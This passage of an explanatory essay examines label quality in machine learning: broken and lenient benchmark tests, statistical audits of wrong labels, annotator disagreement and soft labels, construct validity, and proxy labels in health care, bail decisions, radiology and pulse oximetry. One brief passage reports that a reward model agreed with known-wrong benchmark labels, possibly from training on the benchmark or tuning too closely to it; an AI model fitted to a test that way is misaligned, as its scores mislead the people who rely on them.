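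OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which soon had the same problem. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), OpenAI later judged about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revision that flagged 200 of the 731 tasks and kept 642 after repairs.

Tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) presents stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. Of 11,041 code changes that had passed the original tests, 2,184 failed the new ones, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). All of the top 30 systems changed rank. But in 53 of the 500 tasks, the first version of the stricter tests required details specific to the original programmer's fix, which could exclude correct solutions. The researchers had to revise or remove those tests.

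A program can be labeled correct even though its tests never ran. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeats a study of how often AI reviewers reject correct programs. For one of the source benchmarks, the released code defined the tests but never ran them, so it could not have caught a faulty program. Farrag audited the labels and found real bugs in some of the rejected programs that had been labeled correct. By the original labels, the reviewers wrongly rejected 20.3% of the correct programs when they also had to explain and fix the fault. After the audit and the removal of repeated programs, the figure was 5.9%.

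### Finding wrong labels from the pattern of answers

People can't recheck every label in every benchmark, so it helps to know which ones are likely to be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look at which models fail each question. Suppose the right answer to a four-option question is C, but the answer key has B. Weak models guess, so about a quarter of them choose B. Strong models choose C, so almost none of them match the key. If the key is right but the question is hard, about a quarter of weak models match the key, and strong models match it more often. Most models may fail both kinds of question, so counting failures isn't enough to distinguish them.

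Land and Bikel collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. They removed questions that carried no information, mostly because nearly every model had given the same answer. Then they estimated each model's ability from the questions where generally better models did better. With these abilities fixed, they described each question by a curve from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams:

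P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

P is the probability that a model with ability θ matches the answer key, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The question's difficulty is b, and a sets how steeply the curve changes around b. The probability that a very weak model matches the key, perhaps by guessing, is c, and the probability for a very strong model is d.

For each question, they fitted the curve twice, first with d set to 1, which means the best models should almost always match the key, and then with d set to 0, which means the best models should almost never match it. If the second curve fits the answers better, the label is suspicious, and how much better it fits determines the label's place in a queue for human review.

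This flagged 874 questions. GPT-5.4 judged whether the labels were wrong, because people could not review 20,000 questions. Of the 200 most suspicious, leaving aside those with no single best answer, it judged 95% to be mislabelled. A much simpler method, which counts how often the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key, reached 91.5%, so most of the benefit comes from using strong models. Strong models may also share a mistake, which produces the same pattern as a wrong label. Land and Bikel therefore use the list to select questions for review and don't replace labels automatically.

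Judges can also disagree about which labels are wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of 450 suspicious items in HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired chatbot answers that records which one a person preferred. One model confirmed 191 errors, but models from three companies all agreed on only 38. Such disagreement is less surprising for preferences than for questions with one correct answer, such as arithmetic.

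Many of the errors that Land and Bikel found had been copied from older benchmarks by people who built new ones without checking the answers. Translation can add more errors. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) found an Icelandic multiple-choice question whose correct answer, the country Turkey, had been translated as the bird. In their sample from the machine-translated Icelandic version of MMLU, fewer than 10% of the questions were free of faults.

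A list of wrong labels can also help identify models that have learned them. Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, agreed with labels flagged as wrong 78% of the time on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the benchmark data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but its answers alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

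### Training on wrong labels

Wrong labels in training data often do less harm than wrong labels in a test, provided they are random. The usual way to describe them is a table of probabilities that one class is recorded as another. For a careless annotator of cats and dogs, it might look like this:

| What the photograph shows | Recorded as "cat" | Recorded as "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| A cat | 90% | 10% |
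| A dog | 20% | 80% |

With 500 photographs of each animal, this annotator would label 50 cats as "dog" and 100 dogs as "cat", so 150 of the 1,000 labels would be wrong. A model can still learn the task from these labels. Four out of five photographs of dogs are labelled "dog", so "dog" remains the best guess for a dog. With enough photographs, the random errors largely cancel out, but the model learns to be only 80% confident about even the most obvious dog.

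If the developer knows the table, training can correct for this. Suppose the model gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a cat and a 10% chance of showing a dog. According to the table, the probability that the annotator would record "cat" is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Training compares the recorded label with this 83% instead of the original 90%. Because the table accounts for the annotator's mistakes, the model doesn't have to reproduce them. The developer can estimate the table by having experts relabel a sample, or with confident learning. Alternatively, the developer can use confident learning to find the examples most likely to be mislabeled and remove them before training.

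The table rests on the assumption that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. Northcutt and colleagues call this reasonable because, for example, people are more likely to mistake a tiger for a cheetah than for a CD player. But suppose the annotator labels every Pomeranian "cat" and every other dog correctly. If a fifth of the dogs are Pomeranians, the table still has 20% in the same cell, but the errors no longer cancel out because they all fall on Pomeranians, and the model learns to label Pomeranians as cats.

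More photographs labeled by the same annotator would only reinforce the mistake, and a test set labeled by that annotator would have the same mistake scored as correct. The correction would fail because it assumes the same 20% error rate for a Pomeranian as for a Labrador. Confident learning would probably miss the errors too, since the model's predictions would match the labels, so someone who knows dogs would have to check the photographs.

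Real errors are often of this kind. Human checks in the 2021 study suggested that most of the noise in those benchmarks was systematic. In the text-to-SQL audit, one fine-tuned system lost points on two corrected questions because it left out the same keyword that the annotators had.

Correcting training data can be difficult. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 programming tasks used for training, where a faulty test can teach a model that a correct fix is wrong. The auditors counted a test as too strict only if it rejected a reasonable alternative fix when they ran it. They then tried to repair the tasks with such tests, usually by adding the missing requirement to the description, but only 184 of 588 attempts passed their checks.

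Northcutt and colleagues recommend spending limited money on the test labels first, even if that leaves the training labels worse. This is good advice because a reliable test can show what a model has learned from bad training data, as long as the people who check the test labels don't make the same mistakes as the original annotators.

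## What if competent people disagree about the label?

Two careful people can read the same comment and the same instructions and still disagree about whether the comment is toxic. Researchers can measure how often this happens. They can then merge the answers into one gold label, or keep the separate answers and use them to train and test models.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two annotators each mark the same 100 comments as "toxic" or "fine":

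| | Second annotator: toxic | Second annotator: fine |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: toxic | 60 | 10 |
| First annotator: fine | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 comments. But each of them called 70% of the comments toxic, and two people who handed out labels at random at that rate would often agree too. Both would say "toxic" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and "fine" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so chance alone would produce 58% agreement. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

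κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss's kappa extends the measure to three or more annotators.

The same 80% agreement can give very different kappas. If each annotator had called half the comments toxic, kappa would be 0.60. If each had called 90% toxic, it would be −0.11, because they would never have agreed that a comment was fine. Kappas are therefore hard to compare across datasets with different mixtures of categories.

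Two annotators who misread the instructions in the same way would agree perfectly, so a high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right. Annotators sometimes disagree because they don't know enough, but a low kappa doesn't show whether that is the reason. *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?* reports a similar statistic, AC1, for how consistently dermatologists got nail disorders right when they could list alternative diagnoses. It was 0.57 for residents, 0.74 for board-certified dermatologists and 0.92 for nail specialists. The lower figures are very uncertain, but the trend suggests that much of the residents' disagreement came from inexperience.

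### Merging several answers into one

The usual way to merge answers is a majority vote, which fails when there is a tie. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six specialists classified skin samples as either a cancer or a wart. The accuracy figures for each diagnosis exclude samples that split them three to three, because those samples had no majority label. This removes some of the hardest cases from the score.

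A majority vote also counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the annotators' reliability and the true labels together, without an answer key. It starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate a table of error rates for each annotator, like the one for the careless annotator of cats and dogs. It then uses the tables to recalculate how likely each possible label is for each item, which gives more weight to annotators who seem reliable. The method repeats both steps, with the new probabilities in place of the first guess, until the numbers stop changing.

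Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time says "yes", and two who are right 60% of the time say "no". Before anyone votes, the two answers are equally likely. If the true answer is "yes", the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is "no", the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of "yes" is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.80, although the majority said "no". At least six of the weaker annotators would have to say "no" to make "no" the more probable answer.

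This calculation assumes that every item has one right answer and that annotators make their mistakes independently. Both assumptions can fail. Suppose five annotators label 100 comments, of which 40 are plainly toxic, 30 are plainly fine and 30 are sarcastic insults. Everyone agrees about the plain cases. Two annotators consider the sarcastic insults toxic and three don't, so the majority vote labels them "fine". The method then estimates that the two wrongly call half of the fine comments toxic, and it gives their "toxic" votes less weight.

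If we replace one of the three with somebody who shares the view of the two, the method labels the sarcastic insults toxic. The two annotators who still call them fine now seem to miss 30 of the 70 toxic comments. Their answers haven't changed, but the method now rates them as unreliable instead of reliable. It treats a consistent minority view as inaccuracy because it can only estimate how often a person departs from the presumed truth. This is usually what we want for photographs of cats and dogs, but for toxic comments it settles the dispute in favour of whichever view was more common among the annotators.

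### Wrong labels and blurred categories in one dataset

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) found both errors and legitimate disagreement in the same benchmark. The task is to choose the meaning of a word in a sentence from a fixed list. For "bank", the list might include the riverside and the institution. The lists come from WordNet, which also supplied ImageNet's categories. The benchmark had 4,917 words to classify, and other researchers had already corrected it once, in 2022.

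Philippov and colleagues ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 on the benchmark and flagged the 363 items where at least six of them disputed the label. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed each flagged item separately. They could choose a sense or say they couldn't answer. They didn't see the recorded label, although the screen highlighted the senses that the earlier annotation or the models proposed, without showing where each came from. If at least two lexicographers chose the same sense, it became the label.

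This procedure changed 211 labels and confirmed 96. It removed the other 56 items, 27 because at least two lexicographers couldn't answer and 29 because the three reached no consensus. In one unanswerable item, the writer wished that political leaders were "mute", but the only sense available was being unable to speak because of deafness.

Some of the old labels were plainly wrong. In a sentence about American companies buying stakes in auctioned "fields", the word was labelled with the sense for cleared, enclosed land. All three lexicographers chose the sense that covers oil fields. With the corrected labels, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 91.8% to 95.6%. Claude Fable 5 reached 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%. These scores are too close to rank the three models. ConSeC, an older specialised system, gained only 0.7 points.

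A label could change only if GPT-5.5 had disputed it, so the corrections might have favoured that model. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the flagging, gained 3.3 points from the same corrections, so the improvement isn't limited to GPT-5.5. The models may still share mistakes that this procedure would miss. On the 307 items that kept or received a label, the average kappa was 0.79 between models and about 0.55 between models and lexicographers. Because the 363 items were not a random sample, the 211 changes don't give an error rate for the whole benchmark.

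The lexicographers often disagreed with one another too. All three chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the 363 items, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.537. Many disagreements were over very fine distinctions. For the phrase "fundamental insights", WordNet separates "involving basic facts or principles" from "far-reaching and thoroughgoing in effect". One lexicographer chose the first, another chose the second, and the third chose both, commenting, "Both senses fit perfectly".

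When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses and rescored the same answers, three-way agreement rose to 63.1% and kappa to 0.740. People agree more easily when they have fewer options, so the researchers also merged senses at random 1,000 times, into groups of the same sizes. Random merging raised kappa by 0.09 on average, less than half the 0.20 from merging related senses. The main grouping came from the company that employs most of the researchers. Three public groupings raised kappa less, to between 0.575 and 0.683, so the size of the improvement depends on how the senses are grouped.

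Coarser senses also raised the three leading models' average accuracy on the 307 hard items from 66% to 87%. These items were difficult partly because the list included distinctions that experts don't make consistently. The wrong label on "fields" needed correcting. For "fundamental insights", a more careful annotator wouldn't help, and merging the two senses or accepting both would be better.

The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to relabel the 226,036 examples used to train older systems, which changed the label in 21% of cases. Three older systems, retrained on the new labels with nothing else changed, scored 2.4 to 3.4 points higher on the standard test, which kept its original human labels. The new labels must therefore be better on balance, but that doesn't settle which sense of "fundamental" is right.

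Of the 307 labels that remained after the review, 183 had the support of only two lexicographers. Philippov and colleagues kept a single label for each item because they wanted a benchmark they could defend item by item, but they also published every lexicographer's choice.

### The case for keeping the disagreement

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators that don't come from inattention. These differences can arise because an item is ambiguous, an annotator is unsure, people hold different views, or several answers are correct. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that the answers can't all be right.

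Such variation is common in language tasks. In natural language inference, annotators read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Plank reports that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data for this task. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "yeah i can believe that", followed by "I agree with what you said." Two annotators thought the first implied the second, and two thought it did not. Both readings seem reasonable, since people say "I can believe that" to agree, but you can also believe a claim without quite agreeing with it.

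Another of their examples asks annotators to rate, from −5 to 5, how close in meaning "Have you seen an alien craft?" is to "Have you ever seen an alien?" The four annotators answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average of 1.25 suggests mild similarity, which none of them reported.

Offenhuber quotes Aroyo and Welty's 2015 argument that disagreement "is not noise but signal". The word-sense study supports this, because the lexicographers' disagreements showed which senses people can't reliably tell apart. Plank also cites work by Jamison and Gurevych in which training a model only on items with high agreement sometimes lowered its performance.

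The best argument for publishing the separate answers is that nobody can recover them from a majority vote, and anyone who wants a single label can still merge them later. The mushroom dataset lost the category "unknown edibility" in a similar way. Plank therefore asks researchers to release each annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of a dataset. Releasing them also lets others check who was outvoted, which matters when people dispute whose views should count.

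A 60/40 split among annotators can mean different things. If three people label a blurred photograph "cat" and two label it "dog", the animal is one or the other, and the split reflects their uncertainty. If annotators split over two senses of "fundamental", both answers may be right. If they disagree about whether a comment is toxic, each may be certain but apply a different standard. Plank's definition includes all of these cases, but a model that outputs "60%" is useful for different purposes in each.

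### Training and scoring on the spread of answers

To train on the split over the blurred photograph, a developer replaces the gold label "cat" with a soft label, 60% "cat" and 40% "dog". Training normally penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. With a soft label, it averages this penalty over the labels, weighted by the share of annotators who chose each one:

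| Model's probability of "cat" | Penalty with gold label "cat" | Penalty with 60/40 soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Training on the gold label rewards the model for being as confident as possible, while training on the soft label gives the lowest penalty when the model's confidence is exactly 60%. Some developers use both, with the gold label as the main target and the soft label as an extra one. Others use each annotator's earlier answers to train the model to predict that person's answer separately, then combine the predictions.

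Models trained in this way need a different kind of test. Plank found that most papers proposing methods for learning from variation still scored them against gold labels, which doesn't measure whether a model predicted the split. The Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) competition scores the predicted distribution instead. For categories, it uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. A model that predicts 90/10 for a 60/40 split is 0.3 off on each label, so its distance is 0.6. For ratings on a scale, it uses the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far apart the ratings are. If everyone rated a reply 2 for sarcasm, a model that predicts 3 has a distance of 1 and a model that predicts 6 has a distance of 4.

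Fifteen teams submitted predictions in 2025. For one dataset, annotators judged whether the replies in 18,778 Twitter and Reddit exchanges, in nine languages, were ironic. The best system's average distance from the annotators' distribution was 0.422, compared with 0.518 for always predicting the most common distribution, so the system had learned something about which replies people disagree about.

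Predicting individual annotators' answers was harder. The best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent label, and no other team did significantly better than that. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest this was because the dataset had so many annotators (506).

In the dataset with the alien question, the same four people rated all 500 pairs and explained their ratings. The best system, which used these explanations, was off by about 0.8 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the simple rule. Having a lot of information about a few people helps. But everyone in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether a system could predict a new person's ratings.

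EXIST 2026, a competition on detecting sexism, applies the same approach to memes. *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (2026) describes a track in which the target is the distribution of the annotators' answers. Another question is whether a sexist meme promotes sexism or portrays it to condemn it. The organisers also supply brain recordings, heart rates and eye movements from people exposed to the material, according to UNED's *Why EXIST?*. These measurements could show how strongly a meme affects someone, but a racing heart might mean that the viewer was offended by the meme or angry about the sexism it condemns.

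### When there is a fact behind the disagreement

In medicine, experts can disagree about a question that has a definite answer. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* describes a typical procedure for labelling skin conditions. Three dermatologists independently reviewed up to six photographs of each case and the patient's history. Each listed possible diagnoses with a confidence score from 1 to 5, and the researchers matched these to a list of 419 conditions. To score a program in the usual way, researchers combine such lists into a single diagnosis.

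Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues showed in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023; final version in *Medical Image Analysis*, 2025) that this last step can make a program look better than it is. Suppose the panel's merged diagnosis for a certain kind of photograph is always eczema, but 60% of these patients have eczema and 40% have psoriasis. A program that always answers "eczema" scores 100% against the merged labels but diagnoses only 60% of the patients correctly.

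Stutz and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty. One is the annotation, because a few dermatologists may be unreliable or may not represent what most dermatologists would conclude. More or better experts would reduce this uncertainty. The other is the case itself, because the photographs may not contain enough information to decide. Adding dermatologists wouldn't settle such a case, though a further test might. They used statistical models to produce a range of plausible distributions over the diagnoses, rather than merging the lists by a fixed rule, which can eliminate a minority diagnosis altogether. They then scored the program against that range.

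For some diseases, the tests themselves conflict. *The problem with the ‘truth’* points out that scans, surgical reports and tissue samples often give different answers about endometriosis, and proposes labels that express how likely the disease is. This is sensible, but a label of 70% is useful only if about 70% of the patients who receive it have the disease, and three radiologists' votes don't guarantee that. For toxic language, by contrast, there may be no further test to run, and the share of people who object could be what a developer wants to know.

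### Careless answers, scores and decisions

Some variation in labels comes from carelessness. If four annotators call a comment fine and one calls it toxic, the soft label is 20% toxic whether the fifth person had a considered objection or clicked the wrong button. When Geiger's students compared their answers about the same papers, they usually found that one of them had missed a passage. Training a model to reproduce that variation would be a waste. Plank agrees that researchers need to separate errors from real variation and calls this an important challenge.

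One way to separate errors from legitimate disagreement is to ask people for their reasons. For the VariErr dataset, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each answer. They then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, supported its label. An answer is probably an error if nobody would defend it on a second look, and probably a legitimate reading if others accept it. But LeWiDi used only the first-round answers, so its targets may include answers the annotators would have withdrawn.

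Even if every annotator is careful, five is a small sample. Suppose 60% of all readers would call a reply ironic. If we ask five of them at random, there is a 32% chance that most will say it isn't, in which case the gold label would be the minority view. A soft label is better, but still unreliable. A perfect model that predicted 60/40 would have an average Manhattan distance of 0.33 from the answers of five random readers. Even if 90% of readers agreed, the average distance would be 0.24. The irony dataset had about five annotators per item, so a good part of the winning score of 0.422 may come from the small samples rather than the model's mistakes.

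Uma and colleagues warn that researchers must still agree on how to score a model, and a 2026 SemEval competition shows the difficulty. The organisers had at least five people read a short story containing an ambiguous word and rate the plausibility of one of its meanings from 1 to 5. A system's answer counts as correct if it is within one standard deviation of the average rating, or within one point if the standard deviation is less than one. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was correct on 79.4% of the test items and that its ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.731.

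But suppose the five ratings are 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5. The average is 3.4 and the standard deviation is about 2, so any answer from 2 to 5 counts as correct. A system would be marked right for answering 3, which nobody chose, and wrong for answering 1, which two of the five people chose. The more people disagree, the more lenient the test becomes. The Wasserstein distance would reward a system for predicting the split between readers, but if the system gives only a single rating, that rating has to be treated as a prediction that everyone agrees. The two measures test different abilities, so neither is simply correct.

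Keeping each annotator's answer is useful even when someone has to make a single decision, such as whether to delete a comment or take a tissue sample. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as taking an unnecessary sample, a doctor should take a sample whenever the chance of cancer is above about 5%. The doctor can't make that decision from a label that records only the most likely diagnosis. Similarly, one platform might delete comments that at least half of its readers consider toxic, while another might set the threshold at a fifth. Both could use the same dataset if it kept the individual answers.

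## When does an accurate record measure the wrong thing?

Annotators can all agree on a correct label that measures something other than what people want to know. Britain's Universal Credit system, for example, adjusted welfare payments to a claimant's monthly income, which it calculated by adding up the wages that arrived in a one-month period. If one monthly salary of £1,000 arrived on March 30 and the next on April 29, both could fall in the same period. The system recorded both payments correctly, but it then treated the claimant as earning £2,000 a month, twice their actual income, and paid too little.

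### Construct validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses this case, which Human Rights Watch reported, to introduce computer scientists to measurement theory from the social sciences. The theory starts from constructs, which are things nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. To measure a construct, people pick something they can observe and assume how it relates to the construct. Someone who measures socioeconomic status by income assumes that the two rise and fall together, which is wrong for an artist with a large fortune and a small income. Income is then a proxy label for status, and its construct validity is how well it captures status.

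A measure should also be reliable, meaning it gives similar results as long as the construct stays the same. Some American school districts score teachers by the change in their students' test results. One New York teacher with 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. But a reliable measure can still be invalid. The average of many readings from an unbiased ruler approaches a person's true height, but the average of many heights from dating profiles does not, because people overstate their height there, men more than women.

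Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects:

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A chief executive should get a different status from a barista |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Income leaves out wealth, education and occupation |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures that people have good reason to trust? | One teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents |
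| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other construct by accident? | A measure of status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that nobody used to build it? | Status should predict some of what people buy |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already believe about the construct? | People of lower status tend to have worse health |
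| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Schools under pressure to raise scores teach to the test |

Accuracy on a test set doesn't show whether the labels measure the right thing. Even if a model predicted everyone's income perfectly, we would still not know how well income measures status.

Psychologists disagree about whether the last row belongs in the table. Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid if differences in the attribute it is meant to measure cause differences in the scores. The effects of using the test are then a separate matter. On this view, a thermometer is a valid measure of temperature even if an employer uses it to decide whom to dismiss. This definition is simpler, but someone still has to examine the effects of using the test.

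The same questions apply to AI benchmarks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to language models that grade other models' answers. But according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), construct validity still gets limited attention in AI evaluation.

### Cost as a measure of illness

A well-documented case of a misleading proxy comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers give some patients with complex illnesses extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

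For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusual access to one widely used tool. They knew its input data, its scores and what its developers had trained it to predict. They also had the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

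The tool did not use race, and it predicted the cost of care about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. Their diabetes and high blood pressure were also more severe.

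Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient's care cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, such as difficulty with transport or childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. Because the score predicted cost, a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. A more accurate prediction of cost would not have helped, since the costs themselves differed.

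To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swap used each patient's actual number of illnesses, which a tool would have to predict, so the result doesn't estimate what a better label would do.

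They tested the effect of the label separately by training three new models on the same patients, in the same way, with different targets. The table describes the patients whom each model put at or above the 97th percentile:

| The model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
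| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors' judgement had much less effect. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores. That difference could easily be chance.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%.

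Jacobs and Wallach treat the 18% share of Black patients in the programme as a warning sign because Black Americans' health is much worse on average. But only about 12% of the patients in the sample were Black, so someone comparing only these two shares might have concluded that the tool favoured Black patients. The researchers found the problem by comparing the health of patients with equal scores.

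The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only diagnosed illnesses. The Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so more of their illnesses may have gone undiagnosed, and the true gap would then be larger. Illness is also an imperfect measure of benefit, because some very sick patients might gain little from an extra nurse. An insurer planning its budget would have good reason to predict cost, and a hospital's choice of what to predict is partly a moral decision.

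### Outcomes that nobody can record

The hospital had records of costs and illnesses for everyone it scored, but sometimes the decision a model is supposed to improve determines which outcomes can be observed. When an American judge releases a defendant before trial, the court finds out whether that person returns to court. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns whether they would have returned, so the records contain labels only for released defendants. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017.

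Suppose 100 young defendants have identical written records. Fifty of them come to the hearing with their families. The judge takes this as a good sign and releases them, and 5 later miss their court date. The judge jails the other 50, of whom 20 would have missed theirs. A model that has only the written records learns that 10% of such defendants miss their court date. If the court followed the model and released all 100, 25 would miss it. A test set would not reveal the mistake because it would also contain only defendants whom the judge had released.

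Differences between judges offer a partial solution. Suppose cases go to judges more or less at random, and lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants while strict ones release 80. Researchers can start with the 90 whom lenient judges released and use the model to choose 10 of them to jail. They then compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 whom strict judges released. All of these outcomes are known, but the comparison covers only people whom a lenient judge would release.

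In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues applied this idea to cases from New York City. They estimated that a model could reduce missed court dates by up to about 25% without increasing the number of people jailed, or reduce the number jailed by up to about 42% without increasing missed dates. These larger estimates are less certain than the comparison between judges, which also favoured the model, because the researchers had to fill in missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records.

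Even for people who are free, the recorded outcome may not be the one that matters. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of committing another crime, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Suppose 100 people return to each of two neighbourhoods, and 20 in each commit a new offence. If the police arrest 10 of the 20 in one neighbourhood and 5 in the other, the labels show reoffending rates of 10% and 5%. A model that learns these labels perfectly will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as likely to reoffend. False arrests can distort the labels further.

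Jacobs and Wallach point out that comparing COMPAS with other scores wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because many of those scores also use arrests. In a well-known dispute about COMPAS, journalists at ProPublica showed in 2016 that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both calculations also relied on official records, so neither could show how the scores related to unrecorded crimes.

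Jacobs and Wallach conclude that a score based on arrests "can only exacerbate racist policing practices". This claim is stronger than their measurement argument supports, because judges without a score also look at arrest records, and a score could be less biased than their decisions. The size of the distortion in arrest records also depends on the offence, since the police learn about most murders but relatively few drug sales.

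### Experts' verdicts without their methods

Expert labels can also leave out much of what makes the experts good. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, spent 11 months at a large American hospital observing how 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, evaluated AI tools. They followed five tools closely. One estimated the age of children's bones, one outlined brain tumours, one sorted chest X-rays by urgency and two assessed breast images.

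The tools had excellent published results, usually given as an AUC, the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen abnormal case higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The bone-age tool had an AUC of 0.989. But when the managers tried the tools on their own hospital's images, all five disappointed them. One manager complained that the brain-tumour tool's outline included half the scalp.

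Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the failures to the difference between know-what and know-how. A diagnosis is know-what, which an annotator can write down as a label. Know-how is what radiologists do to reach the diagnosis, such as comparing earlier images, reading the patient's history, ordering another scan or asking a colleague. The developers of one breast-imaging tool reported that it beat radiologists, but the radiologists in their study had not looked at earlier images. The developers wanted a fair comparison with the tool, which didn't see those images either. Ignoring earlier images would count as malpractice in ordinary clinical work.

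This is good evidence against the claim that the tool was better than a radiologist at work. It is weaker evidence that missing know-how caused the poor results at the hospital. In the trials, the managers scored the tools mostly against the opinions of one or two of their own radiologists. The breast-imaging tool's developers had used biopsies as ground truth, while the hospital used a single radiologist's diagnosis, so the hospital's reference may have been the worse one. One manager said that both the tool and the radiologist were often wrong.

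The managers continued with three of the tools anyway. They thought the hospital's existing method of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would be an improvement. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read the X-rays, so its mistakes mattered less. Before testing it, the managers had changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which affected how many patients went to the front of the queue.

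### A sensor that reads too high

A sensor responds to the world without human judgment, but it can still depend on labelled examples, as a trained model does. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs the two kinds of light differently from blood that doesn't, and the device converts the difference into a percentage. The manufacturer calibrates this conversion by comparing light readings with blood samples from volunteers, which serve as the labels. Skin pigment also absorbs light, so the calibration depends on the volunteers' skin tones.

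In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples from about 10,000 patients. They counted how often the blood sample showed an oxygen saturation below 88% when the oximeter read 92% to 96%, a range that usually suggests a patient is safe. At one hospital this happened in 11.7% of the readings for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. In a second group, from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Doctors call this hidden lack of oxygen occult hypoxemia.

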